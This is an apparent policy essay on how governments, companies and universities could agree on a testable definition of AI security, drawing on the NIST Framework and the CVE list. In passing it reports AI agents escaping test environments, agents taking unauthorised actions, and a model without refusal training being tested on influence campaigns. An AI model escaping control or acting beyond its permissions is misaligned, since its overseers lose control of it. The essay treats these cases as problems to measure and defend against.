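The same approach works for some outward harms, though less neatly. If the assistant's owner wants to write scam letters to pensioners, the owner is the attacker and the pensioners' savings are the asset. Testers can count how often the assistant agrees to help, but it is harder to find out whether the letters would deceive anyone. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run political influence campaigns, using a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model's median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, but Anthropic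 called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

When an agent departs from its task without being told to, there is no attacker, which is one reason the six events compared earlier don't fit a single test. A tester would have to state the agent's task, its permissions and the number of runs instead of an attacker and a budget. The UK AI Security Institute did something like this when it reported how many of its test runs included unauthorised actions and which safeguards it had switched off. This behaviour can be tested, but the results can't be added to a rate of successful prompt injections.

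A precise claim also doesn't settle how much security is enough. Two unapproved payments in 200 inboxes might be acceptable for an assistant that can spend $20, but probably not for one that can empty a company's account.

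## What stops the sectors from agreeing

A supplier can state the asset, attacker, budget, harm and date behind a security claim without anyone's permission, but getting companies, universities and governments to expect this of one another is much harder. One reason is that countries, professions and laws use "security" differently. The other is that the sectors disagree about who should test what. A bank, its supplier and a regulator might all agree that an email assistant has a security problem if it pays a thief, but still disagree about who runs the test, who sees the result and who is responsible for the loss.

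*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that debating the words is a waste of time. It urges the American institute to work on both misuse and technical faults, whatever its name. But the same article shows how a name can mislead. It took the British institute's new name and mission to mean a focus only on harms that have a clear perpetrator. Ten days later, Peter Kyle's letter included models that act without anyone directing them.

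### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both safety and security, including when they discuss AI, as the Center for AI Policy notes. An official who promises in Chinese to test "AI *anquan*" may mean testing protection against attacks, accidents or both, and an English translator has to decide which.

In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a document with the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in that title also appears in the committee's name, where the English has "cybersecurity". The framework also covers attacks such as data poisoning, so English readers who rely on the title could easily miss that it deals with security in the narrow sense.

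Translators have dealt with this problem before. The IAEA's Chinese publications use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. AI negotiators could adopt a similar pair of terms, or list the attackers and harms they have in mind. Either would take little effort, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and it is easy to miss because a Chinese text that uses *anquan* throughout looks consistent.

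### The "super intelligence" order

The US government created its own language problem on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (The Next Web, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

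The order defines super intelligence (SI) as anything US law already calls AI. The statute, which Giella quotes, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so an ordinary spam filter counts as SI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

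Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that uses both terms, and an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" in which half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". NIST is in an awkward position because its own documents have to use SI, but it is a founding member of MOSAIC, which has AI in its name.

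A one-line glossary would solve most of this as long as the two terms have the same scope, but their scopes may diverge. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives only the September definition. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says that from next year Congress will use SI only for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. If he is right and the order stays in force, agency guidance on "SI security" would apply to spam filters, while a law on SI security might apply to only a handful of models.

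### Researchers with different habits

Security researchers and AI safety researchers also tend to work separately. Many security researchers publish at conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, while safety researchers are more likely to publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS or on online forums.

Machine-learning and security researchers also learn to judge evidence differently. Machine-learning researchers usually test methods on the same fixed set of cases so that they can compare scores. Security researchers want to know whether an attacker who has studied a defence can break it. This difference helps explain why most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests.

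Funding can reinforce the separation, as it did when the National Science Foundation paid for work on safe learning systems and left research on adversaries to DARPA. Academic careers also offer little reward for work on terminology. Young researchers need publications, and they can get a better paper from a new attack than from a year on a committee writing a glossary.

These obstacles are not permanent. People from several of these groups wrote NIST's attack taxonomy, and in 2023 the IEEE, an engineering association, started a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Funders could go further by asking every applicant who promises "safe" or "secure" AI to state a threat model. Researchers could then keep their own vocabulary and still understand what their colleagues had tested.

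### A definition in European law

Legal definitions are harder to change than professional habits. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Article uses "robustness" to mean coping with errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" to mean resisting unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance.

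European legislators have put something close to the narrow definition into binding law. An owner who tells an assistant to write scam letters is not an unauthorised third party, and neither is an agent that breaks into a server unprompted. Companies and universities could agree on a broader meaning, but anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU would still have to satisfy Article 15.

The standard prEN 18282 is meant to turn this duty into engineering practice. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Model flaws need not involve an attacker, so even this standard slightly blurs the boundary.

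*Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, adds that the standard addresses security specific to AI systems and "not conventional cybersecurity". ETSI's baseline standard, also European, includes conventional measures such as access control. A company whose model was stolen by someone using a stolen password might therefore have followed one European standard on AI security but not the other.

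Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

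Only EU legislators can change the duty in Article 15. A joint definition could avoid conflicting with it by treating Article 15 as one of several named scopes. A supplier could then claim to meet Article 15 without implying that it had tested for anything else.

### How standards compare with model releases

According to DIN, work on prEN 18282 began on 2 October 2024. The draft appeared 19 months later, in May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 15 May to 14 July as the public comment period. There is no sign that CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standard, had published a final version by early December.

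The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Europeans were still commenting on the draft, and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. If Z.ai kept releasing a model every 59 days, it would release about eight more in the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone systems.

Standards bodies can publish sooner if they put off responding to some comments. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on AI standards if the public enquiry had a positive outcome, and called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. That delay makes sense for a technical detail, but less so for an objection to a standard's scope, since companies would already have built their compliance work around that scope.

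The difference in pace matters more for tests than for definitions. A new model may make last year's attacks useless as a test, but it doesn't change the definition of theft. Officials can also write definitions quickly when few of them have to agree. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their definition of a control incident in October 2026, months after the summer's escapes. They didn't need a vote by national standards bodies, and they labelled the document version 1.0.

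### Secrecy

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's benchmark of hacking ability classified, so people who are not allowed to see its tasks and threshold cannot debate them. For example, a university researcher cannot argue that the tasks are unrealistic, and a power company cannot ask for a lower threshold.

Testing was not very open before the order either. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier companies.

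The government could give some professors and company engineers security clearances to check the benchmark. They would catch some mistakes, but the professors could not publish their findings or explain them to colleagues who lack clearances. Their approval might reassure the public without adding much to what other researchers know.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for failing to agree on terms. The NSA helped write the public definition of a control incident. NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "SI-driven uplift", which is how much AI improves people's ability to do things, which may include dangerous ones. Officials can evidently discuss methods for sensitive tests in public and keep only the tasks and thresholds secret.

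### What companies stand to lose

If AI security includes misuse and harm nobody requested, as well as attacks, suppliers need more tests and more staff to run them. They may also become liable for more kinds of harm. For example, a buyer who loses money when an agent makes a payment unprompted has a better claim if the contract promised "AI security" and the agreed definition covers such payments.

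It is hard to prove that companies choose narrow definitions to spare themselves work. CoSAI's charter excludes phishing emails and malware, which reduces its members' work, but a group also needs a manageable scope to finish its projects. Some companies might gain from a wider definition, because a developer that already pays for broad testing would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

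There is better evidence that sharing information about incidents carries legal risks. The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from test environments. METR is a non-profit evaluator, so outside testers have reason to worry too. Ferguson is also one of the four leaders of the White House task force that is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, so a company lawyer might well hesitate to tell the task force about an escape.

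That same month, NIST, NSA and CISA recommended that developers notify the government about control incidents and share information publicly. Both steps are voluntary. Several companies disclosed escapes that summer, so fear of liability does not always keep them silent, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies left out.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which the SAFE proposal cites as a precedent, suggests a partial remedy. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally agrees not to use pilots' reports to punish them. Congress could offer AI companies similar protection for prompt and honest reports, while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence.

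The companies would also need somewhere to send the reports. In 2025, the White House ordered a centre for sharing information about AI security, but Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that talks were continuing and that CISA's Nick Andersen knew of no completion date. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited an industry source who said that staff cuts and uncertainty at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

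### What universities cannot afford

University researchers need little more than time and a travel budget to help define AI security, but testing is more expensive. The poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues included nine models with 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 260 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each model needed about 2 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion × 260 billion). A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 14,000 hours to train one of them. At $2 per chip-hour, training all nine would cost roughly $250,000, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the experiment, which few university departments could have paid for alone.

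Sending prompts to a commercial chatbot costs much less. But unless the developer has agreed to the research, it may close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak the chatbot. Researchers who need to examine weights or training data depend even more on the developer's goodwill, which may make them reluctant to publish results that embarrass it. They can study open-weight models freely, but their results may not apply to the closed models that worry governments most.

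Public money could reduce the cost of advanced computing, and the Center for AI Policy has called for permanent and full funding of a federal programme that expands access to it. Access to closed models is harder to buy. NIST reports that its testing centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing or copying it. Such software might let an academic check a claim about training data without receiving the data, although the developer would still have to agree.

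### Mandates that keep changing

A company or university that invests in a partnership with a government body needs some confidence that the body will still have the same role in two years. The American testing centre, which began inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, has had three names since 2023. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, lists an initial budget of $10 million for the institute and a consortium of more than 280 members, including major AI companies. The institute signed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

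In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, according to NIST (2025). The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name and adjusted the centre's priorities. The first task on the new list, as SSTI reproduced it, was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

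The change to CAISSI after Trump's September 2026 order was much smaller. The first task on NIST's current list is almost identical, with SI in place of AI, and voluntary agreements with developers still come second. In the list, NIST also tells CAISSI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This could be a reason not to test for harms nobody has yet seen.

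Two of CAISSI's other tasks could make foreign partners, such as European officials, doubt that it would be neutral about a common definition. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Even so, the American and British institutes have continued to cooperate since both dropped "safety" from their names. They tested a model together before its release under their old names, and NIST lists another joint exercise from mid-2026.

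The White House task force is less settled. Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Ferguson, intelligence director Jay Clayton, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and personnel director Scott Kupor. The Next Web reported that it had no budget or statutory authority. The next day, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was "nowhere to be seen".

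CISA's omission was strange because the task force is supposed to work with operators of critical infrastructure, and CISA already does. Trump's June order had also made CISA one of three agencies responsible for the classified benchmark. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had removed a third of CISA's staff and almost every senior career official.

CISA's position had changed only slightly by early December. It co-wrote the October guidance on control incidents, so the government had not excluded it from AI security altogether. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. There is no sign that CISA has joined since.

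Axios' *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (2026) reported on 24 November that Clayton had also become acting national cyber director after Sean Cairncross left, and was expected to stay until the Senate confirmed a successor. A former CISA official thought this could concentrate more authority in the White House. CISA was hiring again, with about 400 candidates going through recruitment or clearance and at least 600 more hires planned. But it still had only an acting director, and the president's nominee faced opposition from both parties.

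Congress could make these arrangements more stable by writing an agency's tasks into law, because a president cannot undo a statute with an executive order. Democrats won control of both houses in November, and *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) predicts aggressive oversight of CISA's budget cuts and of AI guardrails. Trump can veto a bill that assigns those tasks, but he cannot veto hearings, so companies may face more questions about AI security next year while remaining just as unsure which agency will test for it.

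## Who could convene the process and how

Companies that don't know which agency will test for AI security next year have little reason to help write a definition unless they trust whoever organises the work. A good convener would meet seven tests:

- Companies, universities and government agencies trust it enough to attend and to accept a decision they dislike.
- Its staff have the technical skill to tell a good test from a poor one.
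- It has access to models, including some that are not yet public.
- It is independent of the companies whose products people will test.
- It works openly, so outsiders can read drafts and object to them.
- It has the money and the mandate to last until the first version needs revising.
- It has some means of getting the result used, such as a law, a purchasing rule or customers who ask for it.

Some of the qualities a convener needs conflict. An organisation that relies on developers' consent for access to models may be reluctant to offend them, and an intelligence agency that knows a great deal about attackers can't be very open. A convener can borrow laboratories, models or legal force from other bodies, but it must itself be trusted, since few people will join a process run by someone they distrust. Two earlier computer security projects give some idea of what a convener can achieve.

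### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The Cybersecurity Framework is NIST's general guidance on managing cyber risk, and the draft Cyber AI Profile builds on it. President Obama ordered the framework on 12 February 2013 to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. He gave NIST a year to develop it and asked for support from industry and academia. According to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, NIST got the job because it is not a regulator and had often worked with companies, universities and other agencies.

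NIST first asked companies which standards they already used and how well these worked. It received over 270 responses and used them to plan the second of five workshops. The first workshop, on 3 April, was an online broadcast about the order and the process. The other four lasted two or three days each and took place between May and November at universities in Pittsburgh, San Diego, Richardson (Texas) and Raleigh. NIST spread them around the country to attract people from as many kinds of infrastructure as possible, and streamed them for everyone else.

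From the third workshop onwards, participants had a draft to respond to. NIST released an annotated outline nine days before the San Diego meeting and a full draft two weeks before the Texas meeting, where participants discussed it in small groups. In October it opened a 45-day comment period. It published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. NIST counts over 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments.

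Much less is known about what the Framework achieved. Ten months after the Framework was published, NIST's *Update on the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reported that organisations were using it to explain risks to their executives and to tell suppliers what they expected. People particularly liked having a common language for cybersecurity, although some terms still confused them. Awareness of the Framework varied greatly between and within industries.

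FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure* explains that an executive order requires federal agencies to use the Framework, while private companies use it voluntarily. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote that it would remain "largely unknown" how much better protected the 16 infrastructure sectors were until the agencies responsible for them reported improvements. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that those agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three sectors. The Framework is therefore good evidence that NIST can get thousands of people to help produce a text on time, but it does little to show that such a text improves security.

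The situation in 2013 resembled today's in several ways. Companies already had plenty of standards, NIST could not force them to adopt another, and many feared that Congress or regulators would. In opening remarks at the first workshop, NIST described cybersecurity as the performance of a system bigger than any one company and "bigger than the government". Supporters of a joint definition of AI security make much the same argument.

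But NIST had an easier task. Obama's order had already set critical infrastructure as the subject, so participants could start work without settling what "cybersecurity" covered. The Framework organised existing practices, while AI testers still disagree about how to measure resistance to attack. The companies were also mainly protecting themselves, and NIST said it did not intend to set up a programme to check whether they conformed. An AI developer has more to lose from a definition that customers can use to decide which harms to test its product for.

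### The CVE list of software flaws

The CVE list began with a measurement problem much like the one buyers of AI systems have now. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and was preparing to buy a tool that scans computers for known flaws. One maker said its tool checked for 400 flaws and another said 200, but the two tools covered about the same number of separate problems, according to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009). The makers counted flaws differently, so Christey could not tell which tool did more.

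Christey and his colleague David Mann proposed a common list at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999. A working group formed to develop the idea and later became a 19-member editorial board. The list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. MITRE took on the job partly because it did not compete with the companies that sold security tools. Companies that would never have cited a competitor's information were willing to use MITRE's neutral identifiers.

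Customers helped the list spread. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with it. NIST recommended it to federal agencies in 2002, and in 2004 a Pentagon agency's order for security software required products to use CVE identifiers. The International Telecommunication Union adopted it as a recommended standard in 2011.

MITRE runs the programme under a contract with CISA, and a board helps oversee it. Hundreds of organisations, including software makers and national agencies, can assign the numbers, but a single government funds the programme. In April 2025, MITRE warned the board that its contract would expire on the 16th. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, who compared the list to a library catalogue and warned that without it defenders would not know whether they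 were discussing the same problem.

Some board members announced that they would continue the work through a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation. They said the board had long worried about a global resource "being tied to a single government sponsor". Hours later, CISA announced that it had extended the contract, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025).

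The programme's funding now looks more secure. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who say the programme appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to put CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

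The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a larger change, a successor funded by several governments, philanthropies and industry, with foreign governments and users of the list helping to run it. CISA argues against privatising the programme or moving it to another steward, because private entities would have conflicts of interest. That is a good reason not to hand the list to software companies, but a weaker objection to sharing the cost and control with other governments.

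The number of flaws is another problem. The list took ten years to reach 38,000 entries. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026 alone, partly because AI helps people find flaws. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the entries. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. One objected that the plan did nothing about the growing share of entries that do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

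CVE requires less agreement than a definition of AI security would. The people who run it have to decide which flaws belong on the list and whether two reports describe the same one, but not how secure a product should be. Flaws in ordinary software are also easier to pin down and fix than flaws in AI systems. But the founders' method would suit AI security well. They started with a few hundred actual flaws and dealt with questions of scope as they arose. MITRE added flaws in wireless technology about five years after the launch, and in 2009 Christey said the programme still had to revisit its decisions about content several times a year.

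### The candidates

NIST has the best record as a convener. It has published the Framework and an attack taxonomy whose authors came from all three sectors, and its testing centre has agreements with developers that give it access to unreleased models. Congress also reinforced NIST's cybersecurity role with a 2014 law, according to HSDL's *NIST releases First Cybersecurity Framework*, so NIST has a firmer legal basis than the White House task force.

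Its main weakness is political. The testing centre is industry's main contact in the government and has the job of promoting American dominance of international standards. Its officials were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreigners and critics of the AI companies could reasonably doubt that it would be neutral. NIST could reduce this problem by putting its cybersecurity staff in charge of the definition and using the centre only for testing.

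**The NSA** knows far more than most of the other possible conveners about what hostile states can do. But it could not explain many of its decisions to the companies and professors it invited, and it wants to use the models it assesses. It would be more useful as a participant than as the convener. For example, it could warn the group, without revealing how it knows, that a threat model omits an important kind of attacker.

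**The National Academies** are independent of both the AI companies and the White House, and they are used to bringing together experts who disagree. But they mostly write reports, cannot make anyone follow them, and have no laboratories for testing models. They do not appear to have published the paper that was to follow their April meeting. They would be a good choice to review a draft, or to take over as convener if the other sectors lost confidence in NIST.

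**ISO, ETSI and the European standards bodies** are the best at getting a definition used. Companies already write their standards into contracts, and European standards can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act. These bodies have also outlasted many governments. But they are slow and rely on others for access to models, so they are better suited to adopting a tested text than to writing the first version.

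**OWASP and CoSAI** are close to the people who build and defend AI systems, and can revise their guidance without waiting for national votes. OWASP has already brought other standards groups together in MOSAIC. CoSAI's members can provide models and engineers, but company executives lead it, so it would help define the tests that its own sponsors have to pass. Neither group can do much about an organisation that ignores its definition.

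**The OECD and the G7** can get governments to make public commitments, and *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* considers them well placed to lead international work. The OECD has permanent staff, but the G7's presidency passes to another country every year, and neither has laboratories for testing frontier models. China belongs to neither, so the government of many developers of the leading open-weight models would not take part.

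**The international network of government AI institutes** has more of the technical skill needed. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

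The network met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests of what models can do. It leaves out the tests most needed for AI security, which are red teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network plans to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from AISI, the British institute.

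The members also have national interests. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would promote high standards of measurement and "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Other members no doubt do the same less openly. The network would still be a good place to find out whether a test designed in one country works in another.

**Federally funded research centres** have secure buildings and are independent of AI developers, which is why Liu suggested them as assessors in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. MITRE, which has maintained the CVE list since 1999, runs one of the centres Liu names. The events of 2025 showed that such a centre depends on its government sponsor. Other countries might also be reluctant to accept definitions from an organisation that works for the Pentagon. These centres seem better suited to running trials than to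 leading the process.

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these strengths and weaknesses.

| Candidate | Trust across sectors | Technical skill | Access to models | Independence from firms tested | Openness | Staying power | Means of getting the result used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and its testing centre | Fair | Strong | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| NSA | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair |
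| National Academies | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| ISO, ETSI and the European bodies | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair | Strong | Strong |
| OWASP | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak |
| CoSAI | Fair | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| OECD and G7 | Fair | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| NAAIMES | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
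| Federally funded research centres | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Weak |

NIST is probably the best convener, provided it shares control. A steering group with members from companies, universities and foreign institutes could approve the agenda and the final text, and a research centre could run the trials. The work would still depend heavily on one government, as the CVE programme does. But NIST's own publications are generally free of copyright in the United States, so another body could continue from the latest draft if NIST had to stop.

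### A workable process

The process could use a deadline and early drafts, as the Framework did, and start from actual cases, as the CVE founders did. NIST produced the Framework in a year, so a year would be a reasonable target for agreeing on terms and writing the first tests. Trials on real systems would probably take longer.

NIST would first need to invite AI developers, businesses that buy AI, security and safety researchers, regulators, and representatives of the public, such as consumer groups. Three or four named people should write the text, because large committees rarely write clearly. The biggest developers might dominate the meetings by sending many staff, though limiting each organisation to one seat would help. They might also stay away, which is harder to prevent, but large customers could say that they intend to use the result. A developer that didn't take part would then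 lose its say in tests that its customers will ask for.

The participants would then **collect cases** before they discuss definitions. A hundred incidents and near misses from developers, banks, hospitals, researchers and CISA would be enough to begin with. Each record would include who acted, what they did, who was harmed and whether anyone had told the AI system to do it. Companies may hold back their worst cases for fear of lawsuits. At NIST's 2014 workshop, many participants said the legal side of sharing information with the government was harder than the technical side. A research centre could receive the reports and remove names before anyone else saw them, though Congress might also have to protect companies that report honestly. Public incidents and red teaming results could fill some of the gaps.

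Once it has the cases, the group could **agree on separate named scopes**. The obvious ones are attacks on AI systems, misuse by people, and harmful actions that nobody requested. Two teams would then sort the same cases independently. If one team put a case under misuse and the other under attacks, the writers would know which wording to fix. Some cases would belong to two scopes, such as a jailbreak that helps a criminal. Lawyers who know Article 15 of the AI Act should attend, along with some of the officials who wrote the definition of a control incident, so that the new terms do not contradict existing ones. The group could easily end up fighting over which scope deserves the name "AI security", so it could agree that any product claim using the term must name the scope. It should also list the harms that no scope covers, such as bias that arises without an attacker, and say who deals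 with them.

Next, testers would **write a test profile for each scope**. For attacks, this could be a form with a space for each detail a testable claim must include. The network's guide leaves out red teaming, but it usefully advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and then check that the test measures it. In a separate article that the British institute summarises, France's AI institute suggests asking which results would change somebody's decision. For example, a bank might decide not to let an email assistant make payments if more than one in a hundred simulated inboxes led to a theft.

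Developers, outside testers, buyers and a statistician should take part in this step. The main danger is that they will choose whatever is easiest to score. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading encourages this, and recommends checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements. For misuse, people would also have to judge how convincing an assistant's scam letters are.

The group would then try the profiles on real systems. At least two laboratories should test the same product independently, using only the written profile. Suppose each attacks an email assistant in 200 simulated inboxes, and the true rate of theft is 2%. A laboratory would find four thefts on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about two. Counts of two and six could easily differ by chance, but counts of two and twenty would probably mean that the laboratories had understood the profile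 differently, and the writers would need to make it clearer.

Developers have to supply the models, and an independent laboratory has to run the tests in an environment with no internet access. Staff from a bank or another likely buyer should check that the simulated inboxes look like real ones. The trial could fail if a developer provides a specially hardened version of its product, so the laboratory could also buy the product anonymously and compare the results.

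After the trials, NIST would **publish the scopes, the profiles and the results**, including the disagreements, but some details of successful attacks would have to stay secret. According to AISI, Canada's AI institute recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and new jailbreaks. Government purchasing officials, insurers and standards bodies need to be involved by this stage because they can get the profiles used. The Pentagon's purchasing rule helped CVE in this way. The process could fail because nobody uses the profiles, or because legislators make them compulsory before anyone has corrected the mistakes in the first version. NIST should also decide in advance how to measure uptake, for example by counting contracts that name a scope, so that auditors do not still have to guess at it eight years later.

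Finally, the steering group would **revise the work on a fixed schedule**. The profiles would need new attacks at least once a year, because developers will train their models to resist the old ones. The scopes should change less often, since contracts will refer to them. The group should base its revisions on new cases, so somebody has to keep collecting them between revisions. This work may stop if a new administration loses interest or the budget runs out. Funding from several governments and from industry would reduce that risk, as long as no company could withdraw its money to punish an unwelcome result. The group should also name a successor before the work begins. The CVE board members who wanted to leave in 2025 had to announce their new foundation when the contract was about to expire, and its website at first contained only the press release.
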